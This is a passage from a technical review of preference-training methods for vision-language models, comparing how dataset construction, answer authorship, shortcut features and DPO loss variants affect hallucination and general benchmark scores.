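The best evidence that newer models lose less comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained two models on VLFeedback under the same protocol. LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score fell by 10.0 points, but Qwen2-VL-7B's fell by only 1.5. Training on their own dataset raised all nine scores they report for Qwen2-VL-7B and its 2025 successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it made LLaVA-1.5-7B worse until they removed answers longer than 150 words. They suspect that LLaVA-1.5's low-resolution encoder cannot detect the details in the longer answers, in which case the training would reward the model for describing details that its encoder cannot detect.

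In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), Qwen2-VL-7B kept its general scores after DPO on pairs it had generated itself. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on the same pairs, kept or improved its scores, and its MME cognition score rose from 609 to 626 out of 800. The paper offers two explanations: a stronger model writes cleaner pairs, and fine-tuning disturbs it less easily. The second matters more for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did not write its own pairs.

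*Reasoning Matters* (2026) extends this to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Preference training on the reasoning raised scores on MMBench and on MMVP, a test of fine visual detail. In *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), six of seven scores on five general benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly after training that penalized hallucinated claims and rewarded correct ones. All three papers report on their own methods, so their results deserve the same caution as the claims for EMPO and PEA-DPO.

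Model size alone has no clear effect on how much ability is lost. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost less on GQA than the 7B version but about as much on SEED-Bench. None of the six papers gives before-and-after scores for models larger than 13 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens at larger sizes. A newer model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, also scored lower on GQA, SEED-Bench and MME after ordinary DPO on the BPO data.

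Newer models can also lose more ability when the training data are worse than what they already produce. Wadhawan and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from their dataset, which came from LLaVA's original training data. On MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 30.9 to 30.0, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 71.0 to 59.0. When they used the same answers in preference pairs with DPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose to 72.4. Supervised fine-tuning trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate the data of a weaker model from 2023, while DPO only trained it to favour those answers over worse ones.

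## Building the preference pairs

The fine-tuning comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B suggests that what a model learns from a pair depends on both how the two answers differ and how good the chosen one is. Developers shape that difference when they decide which tasks the questions cover, who writes the answers and how the rejected answer is produced. Before training, they can also measure whether the two answers differ in ways unrelated to correctness.

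### Covering more than photo descriptions

If every preference pair consists of descriptions of an everyday photograph, training doesn't reward the model for reading charts correctly, but it can still change the style of the model's answers about charts. Broader datasets are meant to avoid this.

Wadhawan and colleagues built their preference dataset, VaPR, from the 665,000 examples used to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5. Filtering left about 270,000 examples, which they sorted by keyword search into ten categories, including colour, size, counting, spatial relations and captioning. The final dataset has 30,000 pairs drawn from all ten. The original data contained far more "yes" than "no" answers, so the researchers balanced the yes/no questions equally between the two. They left out multiple-choice questions. They also left out questions about text in images, because they considered reading to depend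 mainly on image resolution.

Wang and colleagues used a wider range of questions for IPA (Instruction-oriented Preference Alignment). The questions come from 15 public datasets that cover photographs, charts, documents, science problems, mathematics and text in images, and each has a reference answer. The researchers also turned some multiple-choice questions into open ones by deleting the options.

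IPA then produces and sorts candidate answers in three stages. First, Qwen2-VL-7B and several other models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answer each question, sometimes from a copy of the image with added noise or blur. Next, a reviser model criticises each answer and rewrites it. Finally, a verifier model compares every candidate with the reference answer and checks four things:

- whether the reference answer follows logically from the candidate;
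- whether the candidate leaves out a critical detail;
- whether it contradicts the reference answer;
- whether it follows the instruction.

A candidate can become a chosen answer if it passes all four checks, or a rejected answer if it fails any of them, so even an answer based on a blurred image can be chosen if it is right.

For some hard questions, no candidate answer passes. IPA tries these again after training the answering and revising models on the first round of pairs, and in a third round it also gives the revising model the reference answer. The three rounds yield 89,000 pairs. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the average score on seven tests rose from 68.1 to 70.1 with the first round's pairs alone and to 70.5 with all three, so the later rounds added little. Leaving out the blurred and noisy images made a larger difference, lowering the first-round score to 69.1.

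The full results cover two Qwen models and, with a reduced dataset, LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Test | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B, long answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, average | 50.0 to 54.3 | 54.7 to 55.7 | 25.9 to 26.7 |
| POPE | 86.2 to 87.2 | 86.2 to 86.6 | 84.8 to 85.7 |
| MMMU | 53.8 to 54.6 | 57.6 to 59.8 | 36.3 to 37.4 |
| MMStar | 60.7 to 61.7 | 64.7 to 66.5 | 32.4 to 33.3 |
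| MM-Vet | 63.1 to 64.2 | 65.6 to 68.3 | 29.2 to 34.1 |
| OCRBench | 86.2 to 87.3 | 87.5 to 88.2 | not reported |
| LLaVA-Bench | 76.6 to 84.0 | 75.2 to 87.3 | not reported |

Most of these gains are within the margin of error for a single test, but every score rose, whereas the five other datasets that Wang and colleagues tried on Qwen2-VL-7B all lowered its MM-Vet score. The large gains on LLaVA-Bench are less convincing, because GPT-4 grades the answers to that test's 60 questions and IPA's check for missing details may favour longer answers. The tests don't include CHAIR or AMBER, so IPA's effect on hallucination in free descriptions is unknown.

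LLaVA-1.5-7B got worse when trained on the full dataset and improved only without the answers longer than 150 words. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its low-resolution encoder. But Qwen2-VL-7B trained partly on answers it had written, while LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote none of them, so authorship could explain some of the difference between their results.

### Who writes the answers

A more capable model usually writes better answers, but the model being trained might almost never produce them. This weakens the training signal, because the DPO loss depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, regardless of how high it was to begin with.

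Suppose GPT-4V writes the chosen answer. The starting model gives it a log-probability of −200, compared with −80 for its own hallucinated answer. Training raises the first to −190 and lowers the second to −100, so the gap between the log-ratios is 30. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049 and the gradient has shrunk to about a tenth of its initial strength, so this pair will have little further effect on training. Yet the hallucinated answer is still $e^{90}$ times as likely as the correct one, so the model has learned to avoid one bad answer but hasn't learned to give the good one.

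Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, make the argument in terms of KL divergence. If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the trained model's does not, the divergence between the models goes to infinity. They conclude that DPO can never learn such an answer, which is too strong because a language model gives every answer some probability. However, an extremely unlikely answer needs an extremely large reward to become common.

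Their solution, OPA-DPO (OPA stands for on-policy alignment), makes the corrected answers likely before preference training starts. LLaVA-1.5 first answers questions about images. GPT-4V rates each sentence for accuracy and rewrites the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning on these corrected answers and on good answers from the RLAIF-V dataset. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference model. Yang and colleagues used only 4,800 samples and tested each step separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

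| Training | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |

Each step alone reduced the hallucination rate on AMBER by about a third, and together they reduced it by two thirds. The pattern was similar for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose rate was 27.5% after preference training alone and 12.8% after both steps. Some of the benefit may come from the extra training, because the combined version trained for two more epochs than the version with preference training alone.

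The fine-tuning step also moves the model much further from the original than preference training does. On 200 heavily corrected answers, the average KL divergence per token from the original 7-billion-parameter model was 0.039 after preference training alone, 0.276 after fine-tuning alone and 0.371 after both. Since the fine-tuned model is the new reference, $\beta$ does not keep the final model close to the original. This could harm general ability, but Yang and colleagues checked it only on LLaVA-Bench, where the score barely changed (83.0 to 83.2). Accuracy on POPE's hardest questions fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because the model answered "yes" less often.

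Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, have the model write its own corrections instead. They first tested whether this makes the corrections closer to what the model would naturally write. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe photographs from MSCOCO and selected 200 descriptions that contained hallucinations. GPT-4V corrected and expanded each one, and LLaVA-1.5-7B separately did the same after receiving a list of its errors. For each correction, they calculated its average log-probability per token under LLaVA and subtracted that of the original description. The differences were mostly clearly negative for GPT-4V's corrections, meaning that LLaVA gave them a lower probability per token than its original descriptions, and clustered around zero for LLaVA's own corrections.

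They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,200 pairs of each kind. With GPT-4V's corrections, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 51.4% to 38.4% on Object HalBench and hardly changed on AMBER (32.5% to 31.7%). With the self-corrections, it fell to 12.2% on Object HalBench and 12.6% on AMBER.

The method, AVES-DPO, still relies on outside models to find errors. Two object detectors check whether each object is in the picture, and two Qwen3-VL models of about 30 billion parameters check attributes and relationships. Both models checking a claim must agree before AVES-DPO labels it a hallucination. LLaVA, which has 7 billion parameters, then removes or replaces the errors and adds missing details, and the outside models check the result again. If LLaVA cannot produce a clean description in three attempts, the researchers discard the example. If GPT-4V's corrections did not pass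 through the same filter, cleaner data may account for part of the advantage that LLaVA's own corrections had over them.

AVES-DPO substantially lowered some scores. AMBER coverage fell from 50.5% to 40.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 51.3% to 40.4% in the 13-billion-parameter one, so part of the lower hallucination rate comes from mentioning fewer objects. On MME's perception tasks, the smaller model improved from 1,456 to 1,491, but the larger one fell from 1,528 to 1,364. Lim and colleagues call this a slight decline and suggest that the model became more conservative. The larger model's score for reading text dropped from 132.5 to 72.5 out of 200. A model that gives the same answer to every question would score 50, so strongly favoring one answer could explain much of that drop.

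*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) provides the best-controlled comparison of who writes the answers. In its method, ViPSy, LLaVA-1.5-7B first captions a photograph several times. An image generator draws a new picture from each caption, and a judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the objects that the original and the new pictures share. LLaVA receives this list as a cue and writes eight descriptions of the photograph. The judge selects the most accurate as the chosen answer and the least accurate as the rejected one. During preference training, LLaVA sees only the photograph and the original question, so it has to learn to answer without the cue.

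Nam and Jeong kept the cues the same and changed only the model that wrote the descriptions. The hallucination column averages five scores from Object HalBench and AMBER, and the general column averages MMStar, MMVP and CV-Bench. All rows are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Writer of the descriptions | Hallucination (lower is better) | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.2 | 39.5 |
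| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 | 42.1 |

LLaVA was the weakest of the models that wrote preference pairs, but its pairs were the most useful. Even without the cue, they lowered the hallucination score to 7.1, further than the stronger models' pairs did with it. General ability rose in every case, so answers from other models mainly wasted some of the training signal rather than causing damage. The main results do not include AMBER coverage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the trained model saying less.

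The same paper re-tests OPA-DPO at 7 billion parameters. The CV-Bench score fell from 61.9 to 59.5 and MMStar from 33.4 to 32.8, while MMVP rose from 23.3 to 28.0. LLaVA-Bench had not shown these mixed effects.

Training a model on its own answers does not help if the model cannot tell which answer is better. Wadhawan and colleagues applied the approach of SIMA, one of the released models they had re-tested, to 10,000 of their questions. The model wrote two answers to each question and judged them itself. About 20% of the pairs were exact duplicates. During training, the model ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one about half the time, no better than chance. AVES-DPO and ViPSy avoid this problem by taking the knowledge from larger models or object detectors and the wording from the small model.

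### Making the rejected answer

A developer can either collect errors that the model makes by itself or write errors into a correct answer. Yang and colleagues favour the model's own errors because they argue that training against an invented mistake does little to make the model's real mistakes less likely. When they re-tested POVID, which uses errors invented by GPT-4V, its hallucination rate on AMBER was 34.3%, almost the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B's 34.7%.

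Invented errors have the advantage that the developer can control exactly what differs between the two answers. VaPR makes full use of this. GPT-4o receives a question, a correct answer and an instruction specific to the task, but no image. It then changes only the words needed to make the answer wrong. One question asks how many planes are visible in a picture:

- The chosen answer states that there are four planes visible in the image.
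- VaPR's rejected answer is the same sentence with "six" in place of "four".
- A rejected answer with a length bias would also describe the white trail behind each plane.
- A rejected answer with a style bias would use a different sentence, such as "Five planes can be seen in the image."

The edit leaves "There are" at the start of both answers, and the model gives these words the same probability in each, so their contributions to the DPO gradient cancel. The contributions from the words after the number approximately cancel too. Nearly all the remaining training signal comes from the number, "four" or "six", which the model can only get right by counting the planes.

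This may also explain why supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers did so much harm to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Fine-tuning pushes the model toward every word of an answer, while DPO on nearly identical pairs leaves the style mostly alone. Fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on all ten tests, by 8.3 points on average, with MM-Vet falling from 71.0 to 59.0. DPO raised nine of the ten scores, including MM-Vet to 72.4, and lowered MMMU slightly, from 50.9 to 50.6.

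Near-copies could in theory make likelihood displacement worse, but VaPR's benchmark scores show no sign of this.

Wadhawan and colleagues report average relative gains of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Relative gains look large on tests where the starting score is low. In points, LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 2.3 on average, and half of that came from LLaVA-Bench, where it rose from 64.8 to 76.2. The smaller gains on MMStar (32.6 to 34.7) and NaturalBench (12.7 to 14.5) are more interesting, because answers on these tests are fixed and style doesn't affect the score. The score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, also rose slightly, from 66.2 to 66.7, although VaPR has no multiple-choice questions. So a dataset doesn't need to include every answer format to avoid a loss, at least when its pairs differ in little besides content.

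VaPR's effect on hallucination is less clear. LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score fell from 85.9 to 85.4, and none of the ten tests involves free description. OPA-DPO and AVES-DPO greatly reduced hallucination but had little or mixed success on general tests, while VaPR did well on general tests without showing a reduction in hallucination. These results therefore don't settle whether invented or natural errors are better overall.

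Even with small edits, an editor that keeps choosing the same wrong colour or number creates a new shortcut, so VaPR keeps a list of recently used replacements and forbids them for a while. For long captions, it lists details such as colours, sizes and positions, then changes 50% to 75% of them. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open model, the editor sometimes changed one detail but not the others that depended on it. For example, it might turn a bathroom into another room but leave the bathtub. They dropped captions and abstract reasoning from that version, and models trained on the rest still reached 99% of the scores of models trained on GPT-4o's pairs.

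### When the rejected answer is right

Automatic methods sometimes put a correct answer on the rejected side. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, encountered this when they generated rejected answers by hiding either the image or the question from LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without the image, the model relies on associations from its text training, so it may guess that a bear is brown. That guess is a useful rejected answer if the photograph shows a polar bear, but if it shows a brown bear, training on the pair penalizes a correct answer.

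Their loss, NaPO, reduces the influence of pairs like this. Write $s=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ for the probability that the model in training assigns to the recorded preference. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}}=\frac{1-s^{q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes $-\log s$, the DPO loss. At $q=1$ it is $1-s$. In the gradient, DPO gives each pair a weight proportional to $1-s$, so the pairs where the model's ranking conflicts most with the label get the most weight. NaPO multiplies this weight by $s^q$. For a pair with strong conflict, such as $s=0.1$, DPO's weight is 0.9 and NaPO's at $q=1$ is 0.09. The smaller weight helps when the label is wrong, but it also removes most of the influence of correctly labelled pairs that are hard for the model.

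NaPO adjusts $q$ during training. Zhang and colleagues labelled 100 examples by hand and found that the bad pairs tended to have a smaller difference in log-probability between the two answers. They therefore set $q=1-\sigma(\alpha m)$, where $m$ is the average reward margin in the current batch and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. All margins are zero at the start, so $q$ begins at 0.5 and falls as the model separates the pairs.

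Replacing NaPO with DPO on the same data raised the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination from 25.7% to 29.0%, which is well within the margin of error for 300 descriptions. The difference was larger on VLind-Bench, which tests whether a model follows the image when it contradicts common associations. The score for resisting those associations was 44.0 with NaPO and 32.2 with DPO. But when training used only the answers written without the image, DPO did better on one of the benchmark's two main scores. The main comparisons cover bias and hallucination but not general ability. NaPO may limit the damage from bad labels, but removing them is safer when a developer has the resources to check for them.

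### Checking for shortcut features

A model can learn the wrong thing from a dataset with accurate labels if a surface trait predicts the labels. Wadhawan and colleagues compared the two answers in each pair across five datasets. Edit distance is the number of word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. Short answers have up to 100 tokens.

| Dataset | Average difference in length, tokens | Average edit distance, words | Pairs with the rejected answer longer | The same for short answers |
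|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 3 | 6 | 79% | 81% |
| HA-DPO | 18 | 49 | 59% | 51% |
| POVID | 16 | 30 | 76% | 90% |
| RLAIF-V | 15 | 62 | 55% | 57% |
| CSR | 27 | 97 | 62% | no short answers |

POVID has the clearest problem because, among its short answers, always picking the shorter one would identify the preferred response about 90% of the time without looking at the image. A model can lower its loss by learning that rule, and at small $\beta$ the optimum exaggerates the preference for shorter answers.

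VaPR's 79% looks just as bad, but it probably includes ties. The published shares for longer and shorter rejected answers add to 100%, even though some pairs, like the one about the planes, have answers of equal length. In the group where the rejected answer is supposedly longer, the average difference in length is only one token. Counting ties separately would show how well length predicts the label.

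Edit distance is a weaker warning sign than length, because two answers can use different words without any consistent difference in style. CSR has the highest edit distance, yet the same model wrote both answers in each pair. HA-DPO's pairs also differ by 49 words on average, although GPT-4 had rewritten both answers to match in style. A more direct check is to train a simple classifier to pick out the chosen answer from surface traits such as length, punctuation, number of sentences and stock phrases, without the image. If it is right on new pairs much more than half the time, the dataset contains a shortcut.

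Shortcuts can also show up during training. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher log-ratio. When Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on POVID, reward accuracy quickly reached 1, while with VaPR it rose more slowly and stayed below 1. They take this as a sign that POVID's pairs are easy to separate by length and style. Consistent with this, the starting model already assigned much lower probability to POVID's rejected answers than to VaPR's. But obvious factual errors in the rejected answers would also produce high reward accuracy, so the cause can't be determined from reward accuracy alone.

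POVID's shortcuts seem mostly to make models improve less, rather than get worse. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ConTextual rose from 16.8 to 18.0 after training on 17,000 POVID pairs, and from 16.8 to 20.2 after training on 10,000 VaPR pairs. Qwen2-VL-2B's score on MM-Vet fell from 53.3 to 49.3 with POVID and held steady with VaPR, but a four-point difference on that test could be chance.

A biased judge can introduce a shortcut even when one model writes both answers. If the judge prefers longer descriptions, the chosen answers will be longer. The judge can also be wrong about the image. Yang and colleagues published an example of GPT-4V's feedback in which some of the corrections were themselves hallucinations.

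Nam and Jeong compared their judge's selections with those of two other models. Qwen3-VL-30B agreed in 98.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 95.8%. This makes it unlikely that the selections reflect the quirks of a single judge, but all three models could share a bias toward longer answers or a certain layout. To test for that, a developer can show the judge two correct versions of an answer that differ only in length or layout, in both orders, and count how often it picks each. Object detectors, like those in AVES-DPO, aren't affected by writing style, but they can only check for objects.

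### A checklist before training

The values in the last column are points of comparison, not proven thresholds.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Published values and warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Share of pairs for each task and answer format | VaPR has ten task categories and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers |
| Wrong labels | People check about 500 random pairs | 3% of VaPR's sample failed, with a margin of about ±1.5 points |
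| Duplicates | Share of pairs with identical answers | About 20% in the SIMA-style data; the target is zero |
| Length | Average difference in tokens, and the shares of longer, shorter and equal chosen answers | 3 tokens in VaPR, 15 to 27 in the other four datasets |
| Surface traits | Accuracy of a classifier that sees no image, on pairs it did not train on | 50% is chance; length alone gives about 90% on POVID's short answers |
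| Fit to the model | Average log-probability per token of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, under the starting model | Near zero for LLaVA's self-corrections, clearly negative for GPT-4V's corrections |
| Reward accuracy | Share of held-out pairs ranked correctly in a short trial run | Near 100% almost at once suggests a shortcut or very easy pairs; a lasting 50% means the model is learning nothing |

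## Choosing the loss and weighting the pairs

Even with good pairs, plain DPO can lower the probability of the correct words in a rejected answer along with the wrong ones, because it scores each answer as a whole. It also uses the same $\beta$ for every pair, however easy or hard. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so the chosen one may become less likely, and the model can widen the gap without using the image. Researchers have proposed changes to DPO for each of these faults, but most of the evidence comes from the people who designed the changes. In at least one case, much of the reported gain disappears when plain DPO uses a larger $\beta$.

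### Penalising only the wrong words

A hallucination often consists of a few words in an otherwise correct description. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained HALVA with a loss that compares only the phrases in which the two answers differ. Gemini Vision Pro wrote about 21,500 correct answers about labelled photographs, and the researchers made the hallucinated versions by replacing phrases, about eight per answer. For a pair with $N$ altered phrases, the loss is

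$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{p_i^{c}}{p_i^{c}+p_i^{h}}.$$

Here $p_i^c$ is the probability of the $i$-th correct phrase, given the image, the question and the preceding words of the correct answer. It is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens. The probability of the corresponding hallucinated phrase, $p_i^h$, is defined in the same way, but given the preceding words of the hallucinated answer.

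In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer is "A young man in a white shirt" and the hallucinated one is "A young woman in a black dress". The loss compares "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress", and leaves out the shared words "A young" and "in a". Suppose that after "A young", the model gives "man" a probability of 50% and "woman" 30%. The loss for this pair is $-\log(0.5/0.8)=0.47$. If "white shirt" has a probability of 12% after "A young man in a", and "black dress" 28% after "A young woman in a", the loss for the clothes is $-\log(0.12/0.40)=1.20$. The average of the two losses is 0.84.

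Plain DPO would also cancel the shared opening "A young", as it does in VaPR's pairs, but it would cancel "in a" only approximately. The phrase-level loss therefore makes little difference for a short pair with one small edit, but a large difference for long answers with many edits.

The phrase-level loss also weights pairs differently from plain DPO. The loss for a phrase is $-\log\sigma(\log p^c-\log p^h)$, which is DPO with $\beta=1$ and no reference model. Plain DPO initially gives every pair the same gradient weight, because all log-ratios start at zero. In the phrase-level loss, the weight is $p^h/(p^c+p^h)$, which is 38% for "man" and 70% for the clothes. Phrases that the model already gets right therefore have little influence on training.

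Without a reference model, this term does nothing to limit drift. Sarkar and colleagues add a KL term, computed at each token position $j$ of separate reference answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}}+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_r,t_{<j})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_r,t_{<j})\big).$$

The input $x_r$ and the answer tokens $t$ come from the data originally used to fine-tune the model, so the penalty covers ordinary tasks as well as hallucination pairs. The term follows the paper's pseudocode, which sums over the whole vocabulary. The formula in the paper's main text includes only the token that appears, so it is not a full KL divergence.

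The three trained models kept almost all their general ability:

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | VILA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME perception | 1,510.7 to 1,527.0 | 1,530.1 to 1,544.0 | 1,569.6 to 1,575.7 |
| TextVQA | 58.3 to 58.2 | 61.2 to 61.2 | 65.0 to 64.8 |
| VQAv2 | 78.5 to 78.5 | 80.0 to 80.0 | 82.8 to 82.8 |
| MM-Vet | 31.1 to 32.1 | 36.1 to 37.8 | 44.3 to 44.3 |
| AMBER coverage | 51.0% to 53.0% | 51.9% to 52.6% | 63.3% to 63.9% |
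| AMBER Hal | 36.4% to 32.2% | 30.5% to 30.4% | 56.1% to 54.2% |

As the last row shows, HALVA left LLaVA-1.5-7B with a higher hallucination rate than HA-DPO and EOS did, and at 13 billion parameters the rate hardly changed. Such small changes make the preserved ability less surprising. HALVA and HA-DPO also used different training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the loss.

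At 7 billion parameters, the net gain on MME perception came entirely from the four subtasks that Sarkar and colleagues tracked to choose $\lambda$, which cover existence, count, position and colour. These four gained 16.7 points in total, while the whole perception score gained 16.3, so the other six subtasks lost 0.4 points in total. This is still a good result for preserving ability.

HALVA's larger gains on AMBER's yes/no questions are due in large part to its training data. When trained on all the descriptions but none of the 1,510 yes/no pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 74.1, slightly below the starting model's 74.7. Adding the yes/no pairs raised it to 83.4. However, a run on fewer descriptions reached 79.8 without any yes/no pairs, so it is uncertain how much the pairs contribute.

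The KL weight has a narrow useful range. At $\lambda=0.01$, the 7-billion-parameter model drifted far from its starting point. It endlessly repeated phrases about white and pink houses when asked for a one-sentence caption of a painting. Its description of a photograph of a man and a girl was fluent but left out the man's tie and the girl's dress. Values of 0.3 to 0.4 worked best, and above 0.4 the model behaved much like the original. The best range for LLaVA-1.5-13B was 0.4 to 0.6, and the weight used for VILA was 0.2, so developers have to tune it for each model.

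### Weighting pairs by difficulty

Qiu and colleagues blame the loss of general ability on easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously worse. In their experiments with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rewards on easy pairs rose quickly during DPO while those on hard pairs lagged. Their method, DA-DPO, estimates each pair's difficulty before training and adjusts $\beta$ accordingly.

Two existing models are used to estimate how easy each pair is. The CLIP score is the chosen answer's similarity to the image minus the rejected answer's. The LLaVA-1.5-7B score is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. A large positive difference means the pair is easy.

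The scores have different scales, so DA-DPO subtracts each score's average over the dataset, divides by its standard deviation and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1 using the cumulative normal distribution. Call the converted scores $\hat c$ and $\hat m$. The multiplier for $\beta$ is

$$k=1+\frac{a_c\,\hat c+a_m\,\hat m}{a_c+a_m},$$

where $a_c$ and $a_m$ are the shares of training pairs that CLIP and LLaVA rank correctly. On the BPO dataset, CLIP's score gets a weight of about 53% and LLaVA's 47%. They are good at different things. In a comparison using a larger version of CLIP, CLIP ranked 89% of caption pairs correctly and LLaVA 51%, while on questions about images CLIP managed 59% and LLaVA 85%. CLIP has one clear limitation here, which is that it receives only the beginning of a long answer, so errors near the end do not affect its score.

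The loss for a pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}}=-\log\sigma(k\,\beta\,\Delta),\qquad 1<k<2.$$

Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving less weight to easy pairs, but easy pairs have the larger multiplier. The strength of the push on the gap $\Delta$ is $k\beta(1-\sigma(k\beta\Delta))$. With $\beta=0.2$, it develops as follows for the two extreme values of $k$:

| Gap between the log-ratios | Easiest pair, $k=2$ | Hardest pair, $k=1$ |
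|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 4.4 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.0036 |

At first, training pushes twice as hard on the easy pair as on the difficult one. Once the gap passes 4.4, it pushes harder on the difficult pair. DA-DPO therefore lets the model learn easy pairs quickly and then mostly stop learning from them.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the headline result is a GQA score of 59.8, compared with 45.3 for plain DPO and 62.0 for the starting model. But DA-DPO used $\beta=0.2$, which the multiplier raised to between 0.2 and 0.4, while the DPO baseline used 0.1. An additional experiment varied $\beta$ for both methods. In each cell, DPO comes first and DA-DPO second:

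| $\beta$ | GQA | SEED-Bench | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1,511 |
| 0.1 | 45.3 / 58.6 | 57.7 / 64.2 | 1,409 / 1,398 |
| 0.2 | 58.5 / 59.8 | 47.9 / 64.8 | 1,369 / 1,407 |
| 0.3 | 56.8 / 56.4 | 54.7 / 58.4 | 1,387 / 1,414 |
| 0.4 | 58.9 / 58.4 | 55.4 / 62.2 | 1,402 / 1,378 |

With $\beta$ at 0.2 or above, plain DPO recovers most of its GQA loss without difficulty scores, so difficulty weighting adds only a small benefit on GQA at comparable values of $\beta$. Part of this recovery may come from a different training run, because the baseline at 0.1 is the model released by BPO's developers. On SEED-Bench, DA-DPO protects performance well and keeps a clear advantage over plain DPO at every setting. Neither method recovers the starting model's MME score at any $\beta$.

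Removing easy pairs worked less well. Plain DPO trained without the easiest half of the BPO data still scored far below DA-DPO on SEED-Bench. Qiu and colleagues suggest that filtering discards useful variety. In a separate test, they divided the data into quarters by difficulty and trained a model on each quarter with plain DPO. The table shows the percentage of each model's Object HalBench descriptions that contained a hallucination. The starting model's rate was 54.7%.

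| Quarter of the data | Ranked by CLIP | Ranked by LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| Second hardest | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Second easiest | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Easiest | 52.7% | 46.3% |

Harder pairs reduced hallucination more when CLIP ranked them, but with LLaVA's ranking the differences are all within the margin of error, about ±8 points for 300 descriptions. Qiu and colleagues think the hardest pairs would be less useful than the second quarter because they include rejected answers that are correct. These runs included no tests of general ability, so they do not show that easy pairs cause the damage.

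DA-DPO also outperformed plain DPO on GQA and SEED-Bench in LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. On SEED-Bench, the 13B model scored 61.4 with DA-DPO and 53.5 with plain DPO, but it had scored 67.5 before preference training. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on 50,000 of the pairs, DA-DPO lowered POPE from 88.6 to 80.6 and GQA from 62.5 to 56.4. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless describe general performance as retained.

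The choice of scoring models can also matter. Replacing the standard CLIP with an 8-billion-parameter version lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's SEED-Bench score from 64.8 to 56.2, although replacing both scoring models gave 65.5. Scoring the 180,000 BPO pairs takes about 41 hours on one A100 GPU, almost all of it for LLaVA. Trying a few values of $\beta$ first is a sensible way to check whether this extra step is necessary.

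### Protecting the chosen answer

A larger $\beta$ does not stop the chosen answer from becoming less likely. *ACPO* tries to prevent this by reducing the push on the rejected answer when the gap is already large enough. Write $r_w=\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $r_l=\beta h_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the rewards of the two answers. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-\alpha r_l),\qquad
\alpha=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r_w-\tau}{r_l},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad
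\tau=\delta\,(|y_w|+|y_l|).$$

The target $\tau$ grows with the combined length of the answers in tokens, and $\delta$ is set to 0.1. "Clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the model cannot lower the loss by changing $\alpha$.

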